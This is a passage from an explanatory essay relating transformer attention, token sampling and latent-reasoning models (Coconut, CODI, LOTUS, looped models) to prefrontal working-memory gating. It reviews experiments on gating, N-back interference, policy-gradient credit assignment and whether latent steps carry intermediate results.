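| Ignore, register 1, T | Same | T | T |

In the third row, T has already appeared with register 1, but the model had to ignore it, so the comparison is still with R. The best simple rule the researchers tried was to answer "same" if that symbol had ever been stored in that register during the sequence, which was right 80% of the time.

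The registers exist only in the rules of the task. The network has no slots for them, and the whole sequence remains available to it. Soni and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLPs from scratch on 100,000 sequences.

In the trained model, the first layer gathers the instruction, register and symbol into one vector at the symbol's position. The second layer computes a key from this vector, and the key determines how easily later steps can find the symbol. When the model answered, symbols marked Store received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, compared with 0.4% for symbols marked Ignore. Symbols in the relevant register received 92.5%, compared with 3.3% for those in the other register.

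To test whether the keys cause this, the researchers replaced the keys of one stored symbol with keys from a run where the instruction was Ignore. Attention moved away from that symbol in every test case. Changing the register in the keys had the same effect as storing the symbol in the other register. When they changed the register in the query, attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register, but never to an ignored one. The keys therefore work as an input gate and the queries as an output gate.

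Soni and colleagues argue that keys and queries can be treated as separate gates, even though attention always needs both, because changing one has a different effect from changing the other. The two gates in the brain also depend on each other, since an output gate can't release an item that the input gate never let in.

The model differs from PBWM in two ways, however. The ignored symbol stays in the cache, with a key that makes it hard to find, and a new Store doesn't erase the previous symbol. The model has to favour the newer symbol, and it only partly did. The symbol it needed received 70.2% of the attention, and roughly 22% went to other entries for the same register.

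The network also can't revise a key after computing it, so if an instruction comes after the symbol, only the queries can depend on that instruction. The people Chatham, Frank and Badre tested were in a similar position when the number came last.

### Gating appears only when the task requires it

Soni and colleagues used two easier tasks to test whether gating comes automatically with the transformer architecture, since every transformer multiplies queries by keys. In one, each register had its own set of symbols, and the ignored symbols came from a third set. The model only had to learn what to do with each symbol, and it developed neither gate. In the other, the ignored symbols came from the registers' own sets, so the model had to pay attention to the instruction but never had to tell apart the same symbol in two registers. It developed an input gate but no output gate.

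Even training on the full task didn't always produce gates. Of 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights, 5 reached 100% accuracy and the others scored between 94% and 99.99%. Some of the imperfect models failed the gating tests, with scores as low as 49%, so a model can do well on a working memory task without gating.

Gating helped most with unfamiliar combinations. The researchers tested models on sequences that mixed familiar pairings of symbol and register with pairings that had never appeared in training:

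| Training | New pairings | Familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out from each register | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Full task, 60% held out | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols, ignored symbols from the same sets | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols, ignored symbols from a third set | 88.6% | 80.8% |

In the last row, the new pairings made the model worse even at the familiar ones, which suggests it had memorised symbols rather than learned the rule.

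Adding a third register lowered accuracy on the full task to 95.4%, and training for twice as long made little difference. Lack of storage can't explain this, because the model could still see the whole sequence. Soni and colleagues think the extra register made it harder to learn how to store and retrieve each item. This is supported by the fact that models that had first learned the task with two registers passed 95% within a few rounds of training on three. Practice on the version with separate symbols helped much less. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* gave the same explanation for PBWM networks that did worse with more stripes.

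These results show that attention can learn to gate, but not that it does so in a reasoning model. The models had four attention heads and learned a single task. Training also provided the correct answer at every step, which is much more informative than a reward at the end. The study therefore doesn't test criterion 6, a gate that learns from reward.

### Large models find the letter and still get it wrong

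For larger models, the best evidence comes from the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of T, K, T is a match, but the last letter of T, K, R, T is a lure because the earlier T is three positions back. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

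The models did worse as N increased, even though all the letters stayed in the prompt. Gong measured performance with $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, which is 0 at chance. The median fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back. In 2-back, the models typically accepted 79% of lures that were one position off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

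Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. But a two-layer transformer trained on such tasks could do them perfectly, so the architecture doesn't make these errors inevitable. Either attention fails to find the right letter, or it finds the letter but other letters interfere with the decision.

Gong examined the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a match, these heads had attended to the wrong place in only 16% of cases for 2-back and 7–8% for 3-back and 4-back. In about half of the misses, the heads attended to the right letter but their output already favored the wrong answer. In most of the others, their output was right but later layers did not preserve it.

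Lures caused a different error. When a model accepted a lure, a neighbouring position had nearly always received more attention than the correct one. The heads seem to search for the current letter, and in a lure that letter is in the wrong place. But the model's activations still contained the information needed to reject the lure. In 2-back, a simple classifier given the activations could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's own answers barely distinguished them.

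Gong then changed the activations:

| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Remove half of the letter information at all earlier positions except the target | +0.60 |
| Concentrate the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |
| Disable the ten main heads | −0.93 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

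Removing the other letters' information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. For the largest model, it raised $d'$ in 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38.

A simple model of the decision explains why this helps so much more than sharper attention. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the other letters' information removed, then

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

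where $S$ is the signal from the target, $\beta$ is the bias that the other letters add, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variation they cause, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the remaining noise. Lures make $\beta$ negative. For example, with $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and both variances equal to 1, $d'$ is about 1.4. Removing half of the other letters' information raises it to about 2.2. Sharpening one head can remove only the interference that enters through that head, which is small if most of its attention is already on the target. (The formula also predicts that removing everything should work best, but in practice removing half worked better, and Gong doesn't know why.)

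This means that selecting the right position isn't enough for output gating. In Soni and colleagues' tiny model, each symbol's vector cleanly summarized one item. In pretrained models, the output gate usually opens at the right place for a match, but the vector there also contains information about other items, which gets through along with the target. PBWM avoids much of this problem by keeping items in separate stripes.

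Gong's intervention isn't a practical solution, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target. The models also had to answer without reasoning in writing. A reasoning model could first write down the letter from N positions back, which would give it a fresh copy to compare.

### Choosing a token as an input gate

Sampling resembles a Go signal in that it adds one of the possible next tokens to the text, which keeps no record of the others.

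*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) formalizes such choices as "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but don't affect its environment or earn any reward. An ideal agent would never take one, because it could choose the best real action immediately. Writing "36" helps a model only because the model may not be able to reach 29 without it.

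Reinforcement learning provides a stronger reason to regard token choice as the gate. The weights and the text determine the activations, so repeated attempts at a problem differ only in the tokens sampled. Training can therefore compare attempts that contain "36" with attempts that don't, but it never compares two ways of attending to the same text. PBWM's gates learn from the same kind of trial and error.

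The basic rule for this kind of training is the policy gradient. It changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $A$ is the advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

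$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward.

Suppose that on the pen problem, a weak model has only two options for its next token. With probability 0.2 it writes "36" and then gets the right answer, 29. Otherwise it answers "31", which is wrong. In five attempts, it writes "36" once. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the advantage is +1.79 for the right attempt and −0.45 for each wrong one.

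The network gives each token a score, which the softmax converts into a probability. Raising the score of "36" by a small amount changes the log-probability of "36" at a rate of $1 - 0.2$, and that of "31" at a rate of $-0.2$. The attempts therefore change the score of "36" as follows:

| Token written | Attempts | Advantage | Change in the score of "36" from each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | +1.79 | $1.79 \times 0.8 = +1.43$ |
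| 31 | 4 | −0.45 | $-0.45 \times (-0.2) = +0.09$ |

The average change is $(1.43 + 4 \times 0.09)/5 \approx 0.36$, and the score of "31" falls by the same amount. With a step size of 1, much larger than in real training, the probability of writing "36" rises from 20% to 34%. The success and the failures both make "36" more likely, just as bursts and dips of dopamine both help train the gates in PBWM.

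If the model had been 99% certain to write "36", the factor of 0.8 would have been 0.01, and a success would have changed almost nothing. Training therefore has the most effect where the model is uncertain what to write. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the improvement in reasoning comes mainly from the roughly 20% of tokens where the model is most uncertain.

Standard training gives every token in an attempt the same credit, as *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. An unnecessary "hmm" in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the "36". This resembles superstitious gating in PBWM.

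However, token choice is an incomplete gate. *Adaptive chunking* divides a gating policy into three parts: whether to store an item, which stripe to store it in, and which stripe to read from later. Choosing a token determines what gets stored but not where, because the token always goes at the end of the text. Attention, not token choice, determines whether the model later subtracts 7 from the 36 or from the 12 in the question, so the written reasoning has no output gate of its own.

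### How the reward reaches attention

The policy gradient changes all the weights, including those that produce queries and keys, so reinforcement learning also trains the internal gates, although it doesn't try out different settings for them.

Let $e_i$ be the attention score for position $i$ before the softmax, $w_i$ the resulting weight and $v_i$ the value there. Let $g$ be the direction in which the attention output would have to change to make the token that the model wrote more likely. Then

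$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial e_i} = w_i\Bigl(g \cdot v_i - \sum_j w_j\, g \cdot v_j\Bigr)$$

The bracket is positive if position $i$ supports the written token more than the weighted average. For example, suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the 36 and 0.4 to the 12 when the model writes "29". If $g \cdot v$ is 1 for the 36 and 0 for the 12, the derivative is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$ for the 36 and −0.24 for the 12. After a successful attempt, training multiplies these numbers by the advantage, which shifts attention towards the 36.

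The model could learn this without first attending to the 12 alone and failing. Attention mixes both values, so the gradient can show how a slightly different mixture would have changed the probability of "29", but not whether a completely different attention pattern would have led to a better answer.

Evidence suggests that reward on written tokens changes internal control. Qwen3 models can work with or without a long stretch of reasoning, and an empty reasoning block in the prompt switches the reasoning off. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) left this block in place while training the models on mathematics with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in its reasoning mode.

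They then had the model read the same fixed texts before and after training. Its activations had shifted towards the reasoning mode by 56% of the difference between the two modes. Since the texts were identical, this change must have been internal.

Much of the shift went through a few attention heads that read the empty block. Copying the output of one of these heads from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift. In another experiment, the researchers took the small part of the trained model's activations that best separated the two modes and reset it to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy.

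Training had apparently weakened the empty block's influence on the model's behaviour even though the block was still in the context, which makes this a form of output gating. But it gates only a general mode, and the study doesn't show that training improved the selection of particular results such as the 36.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already had. If that is right, the training resembles learning when to send a Go signal, because a Go signal releases activity without creating it.

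Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changes in individual heads by examining a small Qwen model every 100 steps of GRPO training. Some heads became active and later dropped out, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search for useful heads. If so, the search runs across successive versions of the weights, and training never uses the reward to compare two settings of a head on the same text. The evidence that the heads matter is mixed. Halving the activity of one set lowered the score on a hard mathematics competition from 13.3 to 3.3 but improved the scores on two other tests.

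### Reward without sampling, and sampling without words

Training could also sample the internal gate. *Fully Convolutional Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2016) did this for images. The network chose at random which part of a picture to examine, in proportion to its attention, and training reinforced the choices that helped classify the picture. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to transformers by treating attention weights as the probabilities of deleting tokens. In both cases, the policy gradient contains the probability of selecting a position instead of the probability of writing a token. This is closer to how PBWM learns, but ordinary training for reasoning doesn't include this step.

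Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, reward attention directly but don't sample it. They add a term to the usual training objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[A_t\, D(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{\text{old}})\bigr]$$

where $p_t$ is the current pattern of attention at token $t$, $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the pattern when the model wrote the response, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Training minimises $L$, so it keeps attention close to patterns that accompanied good answers and pushes it away from those that accompanied bad ones. A model for images and video trained this way did better than one trained with GRPO alone on all eight image tests and six of seven video tests. Even a version that wrote no reasoning beat GRPO on five of the video tests. Reward can therefore train a model to select information internally without any written steps.

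Neither token choice nor attention fully matches the gates that dopamine trains:

| | Gates in PBWM | Token choice | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training try alternatives at random? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What gets through? | The content of a stripe, or nothing | One token | A weighted mixture |
| Does it control what the model stores? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through keys |
| Does it control what the model uses? | Yes | No | Yes, through queries |
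| Does new content erase old content? | Yes | No | No |

Attention is closer to striatal gating in function, but token choice is closer in how it is learned. Dopamine carries roughly the same signal to all the tagged synapses. The policy gradient also starts from a single number, the advantage, but uses it to calculate a separate adjustment for every weight in the network.

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank explain that PBWM assumes dopamine trains the gates for movement and memory in the same way. In a reasoning model, writing a token is both an action and a change to what the model can later retrieve, so choosing a token gates both action and memory.

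### Is attention closer to the hippocampus?

Attention in a transformer may correspond to a part of the brain other than the prefrontal cortex. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare attention to episodic memory, or memory for particular events. They propose that the hippocampus stores keys, which help find a memory, while the neocortex stores values, which hold its content. A cue is compared with the keys and retrieves a mixture of the matching values, much as a query does in a transformer.

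In their account, people forget mainly because other memories interfere with retrieval, not because the brain has erased the content. They cite experiments by Richard Shiffrin in which people studied a series of word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. Recall depended on the length of that earlier list, but not on the length of the latest one. If new words had pushed out old ones, a longer latest list should have made recall worse.

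A transformer's cache fits this description well, since it stores many items and new ones don't overwrite old ones. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came after it. These heads behave much like an established model of human episodic memory, in which recalling one item brings back its context, which helps retrieve its neighbours.

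Soni and colleagues accept that attention can support episodic memory but argue that working memory is different because it must track what each register currently holds, however many symbols the register held before. Their control tasks support this distinction, because a model could retrieve items through keys and queries without developing gates. They suggest that attention can provide several kinds of memory, depending on the task.

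This is a good answer about function, but the mechanism in their model still resembles an episodic store, because the ignored and outdated symbols remain in the cache. It is also unclear how well large models replace old information with new. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters for proactive interference, in which earlier items disrupt the recall of later ones. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, without levelling off.

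*Unable to Forget* treats resistance to this interference as a measure of working memory capacity. Soni and colleagues, however, consider vulnerability to it typical of episodic memory, and overcoming it one function of working memory. The same errors could therefore indicate either a limited working memory or an episodic memory that is working normally.

Gershman and colleagues mention that short-term memory might store pointers to information in long-term memory instead of copying it, which would make the two views compatible. In a transformer, the cache could then be the large store, and working memory the small part of it that attention has brought into the residual stream for the current step. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" and then corrects this to 36, both numbers stay in the cache, and a later subtraction will be correct only if attention retrieves the 36.

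## Replacing the text with vectors fed back into the model

If a written "36" helps a model only by carrying a number from one forward pass to the next, a vector that carries the number should help just as much. Latent reasoning models take their intermediate steps as vectors and write only the answer. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing them with models that learned to write out the steps of the same problems.

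### Returning the last vector to the first layer

The best-known design is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built from GPT-2. On the pen problem, it would work like this:

1. The network processes the question and a special token that switches it to latent mode. This leaves a vector $h_t$ at the top of the stack.
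2. An ordinary model would now turn $h_t$ into probabilities and sample a token. Coconut instead uses $h_t$ itself as the starting vector at the next position.
3. The layers process this vector, store keys and values for it, and produce a new top vector, which goes back in at the position after that.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a second special token ends latent mode and the model writes "29".

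The whole output of the last layer therefore returns to the first layer.

A pretrained model has never received its own top vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in stages. They first trained it to write out every step, then replaced the first step with two vectors, later the first two steps with four, and so on until no written steps were left. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors had to help predict what came next but didn't have to reproduce the missing words. An older method, iCoT, also removes the written steps gradually but puts nothing in their place, so the network has to do the reasoning in its existing layers and positions.

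The results come from school mathematics (GSM8K) and ProsQA, a set of puzzles where the model must find a path through statements like "every yumpus is a rempus".

| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
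| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

In mathematics, the model scored 10 percentage points higher with the vectors than with pause tokens, a learned kind of filler, but lower than with text. On ProsQA, the vectors easily beat text, but so did the versions that fed no vectors back. The advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the gradual training rather than the vectors.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the feedback but replaced the stages with a form of imitation. The same model practises two tasks: as a teacher it writes out the steps, and as a student it takes six latent steps. Training then pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Over $M$ layers, the difference to minimise is

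$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\bigl|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\bigr|$$

At the colon, the teacher's activations already contain the information needed from the written steps, so imitating them trains the student to produce six vectors that supply the same information. GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% using written steps. Without the imitation term, it scored 24.5%.

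Shen and colleagues also decoded the vectors into words and trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results they found there. That model scored 34.0%, which suggests that CODI's vectors contain more information than the numbers people can read from them.

### Running the same layers again

Coconut and CODI move to a new position with every latent step, whereas a looped or recurrent-depth model runs the same layers several times at the same position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters. A few opening layers process the input, a core block repeats as many times as the user chooses, and closing layers produce the output. With enough repeats, Huginn uses as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

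*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's loops, and on GSM8K, adding loops brought nowhere near the benefit of writing out the steps.

Newer looped models are much stronger. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, scored 82.4% on the mathematics test MATH500, while Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model scored 59.6%. The two had different training data, but in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) looped models also outperformed a model without loops after the same 50 billion tokens of training. However, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) explains that Ouro runs its loops before writing each token. These results therefore show that loops can make each written step more powerful, but they don't show that loops can replace the steps.

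### Which feedback resembles the prefrontal cortex?

In a looped model, the same weights act repeatedly on their own output, much as neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep exciting one another. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) adds a gate that controls how much each loop changes the state. The gains are small after the third loop, as the state approaches a fixed point, like Wang's ball settling in a valley. A state that has settled can hold a 36 but can't turn it into a 29. The loop also normally ends with each token, so it can't keep anything active over a longer delay.

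The feedback in Coconut and CODI runs from one position to the next and can continue for as long as latent mode lasts, which makes it the better match for persistence. It also comes closer to Wang's definition of working memory because it no longer passes through words. But the network can still retrieve earlier vectors from the cache without keeping a result active. Internalised reasoning and pause tokens don't restore recurrence.

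### Latent steps against written ones in larger models

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared the methods at three sizes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
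| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Written steps | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |

CODI's disadvantage compared with text grew from 0.7 points in the smallest model to 10.7 in the largest. LOTUS, Fan and colleagues' own method, stayed within 1.5 points. It places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over all of them repeatedly:

$$h^{(r)} = f\bigl(E + h^{(r-1)} \mid \text{cached question}\bigr)$$

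Here $E$ contains the learned starting vectors, and $h^{(r)}$ is the output after round $r$. After six rounds, training compares each vector with one token of the written solution. For the pen problem, the first block should encode "3 × 12 = 36" and the second "36 − 7 = 29". The model never writes these tokens, but on test questions the top token read from a vector matched the corresponding written token 71% of the time.

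When the written steps were full sentences, LOTUS got 68.1% and text 68.4%, and the latent reasoning took about a seventh of the time.

These problems are short, though. In GSM8K, 99% of solutions have at most six steps, and LOTUS has one block for each step. Adding more latent steps doesn't help much. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with 6 to 21 vectors, and accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, and some have hundreds of billions of parameters, while *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes tests with up to 8 billion parameters as large-scale for models like Coconut.

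### Do the latent steps hold one result after another?

A latent model could get the right answer without using its vectors as steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters by setting one of the six vectors to zero and letting the model continue. On GSM8K, the answer changed in roughly 10–20% of cases for several of the models, and more for some. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, it mostly changed in fewer than 10%. The middle steps often mattered most, and stronger models changed their answers less.

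They also measured how a change at one step affected the answer the model would give if it had to stop at a later step. With written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence went to the next step, as expected if each result feeds into the following one. The influence of latent steps was less concentrated on nearby steps, and in Coconut an early step often affected the last one directly.

Both measurements have weaknesses. The model never normally receives a vector of zeros, although five other kinds of change gave a similar pattern in the cases Li and colleagues checked. CODI always trains with six vectors, so it has no practice answering after three. Still, the jumps make it doubtful that the six vectors work like six lines of a written solution.

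Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI a task where every intermediate result is known. The model starts with one number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 12 and 7, the steps are

$$3 \;\to\; 3\times12+1 = 37 \;\to\; 37\times7+1 = 260 \;\to\; 10$$

A small three-layer model did form the 37, which was readable at all six latent positions. To test whether the model used this result, Liang and Pan inserted activations from a problem with a different middle result but the same last input. At the first latent position, this made the model give the other problem's answer in 80% of cases. At the fifth, it did so in only 0.5%, although the middle result was still readable there. When the model answered, attention retrieved the 7 directly from the question, bypassing the latent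 steps.

With three operations, CODI formed both intermediate results. With four or more, only the last one or two were readable, even when the model had up to 20 latent steps for 31 operations.

This partial calculation can work because some operations make most of the information from earlier steps irrelevant. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. If the divisor is prime, no multiplication merges different results in this way, so the model has to follow the whole chain.

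| Divisor | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

Written steps weren't always reliable either, and reached only 28.7% with a divisor of 43. The comparison favours text because the model that wrote its steps could take one step per operation, while CODI had a fixed number of vectors. But CODI didn't learn a general method for updating a stored result.

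Whether a model needs its vectors at all depends on the task. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the latent steps from trained GPT-2 models:

| Model | ProsQA, with → without | GSM8K, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
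| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

The last model, which was trained on all the stages in a mixed order, did better at mathematics without its vectors. Perhaps it went back to writing out the steps, as it had in some of its training.

Aswal and colleagues also re-examined the claim that Coconut searches several paths at once. Hao and colleagues had drawn this conclusion from ProsQA, where they found several possible next steps in the same vector, with the right one gaining strength later. But the model with pause tokens showed the same pattern without any feedback, and in arithmetic it contained readable intermediate results more often than CODI did. Finding such results in a latent step is therefore poor evidence that feedback produced them.

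### What words may add

Sampling forces the model to commit to one token. If the final layer's state is a slightly noisy representation of 36, the model will probably write "36", and the next pass starts from the exact vector for that token. This removes the small error, which could grow from step to step in a chain of vectors. Attractors in the brain remove noise in a similar way. But an unlucky sample turns slight uncertainty into a definite 35, whereas a vector could represent both numbers until later evidence favors one.

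It isn't clear how much latent models do this. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model did not always answer the same way. When they scored both answers in the model's usual answer format, the model seemed to have settled on one early. But when they used a separate probe on the vectors, they found support for both answers until the last step.

Sampling also lets a model that writes out its reasoning correct mistakes by solving a problem several times and taking the most common answer. CODI cannot do this because it produces the same vectors every time, which Shen and colleagues count as a limitation.

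The same property makes reinforcement learning harder. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) points out that a vector fed back in this way has no probability distribution, so the standard policy gradient is undefined for it. The paper therefore has the model write special tokens when it enters and leaves latent mode. Training can then compare attempts that switch at different moments, but it can't sample alternative vectors in between. Replacing words with vectors removes the random choice that made token selection resemble the gates in PBWM.

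Words also let the model use what it learned from human writing. A pretrained model has seen many sentences that continue from "3 × 12 = 36", but none that continue from one of its own vectors. This may be why latent models still need written solutions in training. Coconut did slightly worse than a model trained only on answers when it skipped the training stages with written steps. Without the comparison to written tokens, LOTUS fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, still far above the 38.3% for answers alone. In Liang and Pan's experiments, the readable late results disappeared when CODI was no longer trained to write the steps as a teacher.

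### From a latent model to one that writes

LOTUS shows that, once training is over, activations can replace written steps on short mathematics problems with almost no loss of accuracy, provided that the activations can pass through the layers again.

But this doesn't tell us what happens in a model that writes out its reasoning, because a standard transformer lacks this feedback and its training never required it to do without text. Some people learn through practice to multiply large numbers in their head, but someone using a pencil may still depend on the carried digits on the page. To find out, we would have to change those digits, as Zhu and colleagues did with their multiplying model.

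A latent model's failure is just as hard to interpret. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 10.7 points below written reasoning and LOTUS only 1.5 points below, so much of the apparent advantage of words came from how researchers had designed and trained the latent alternative.
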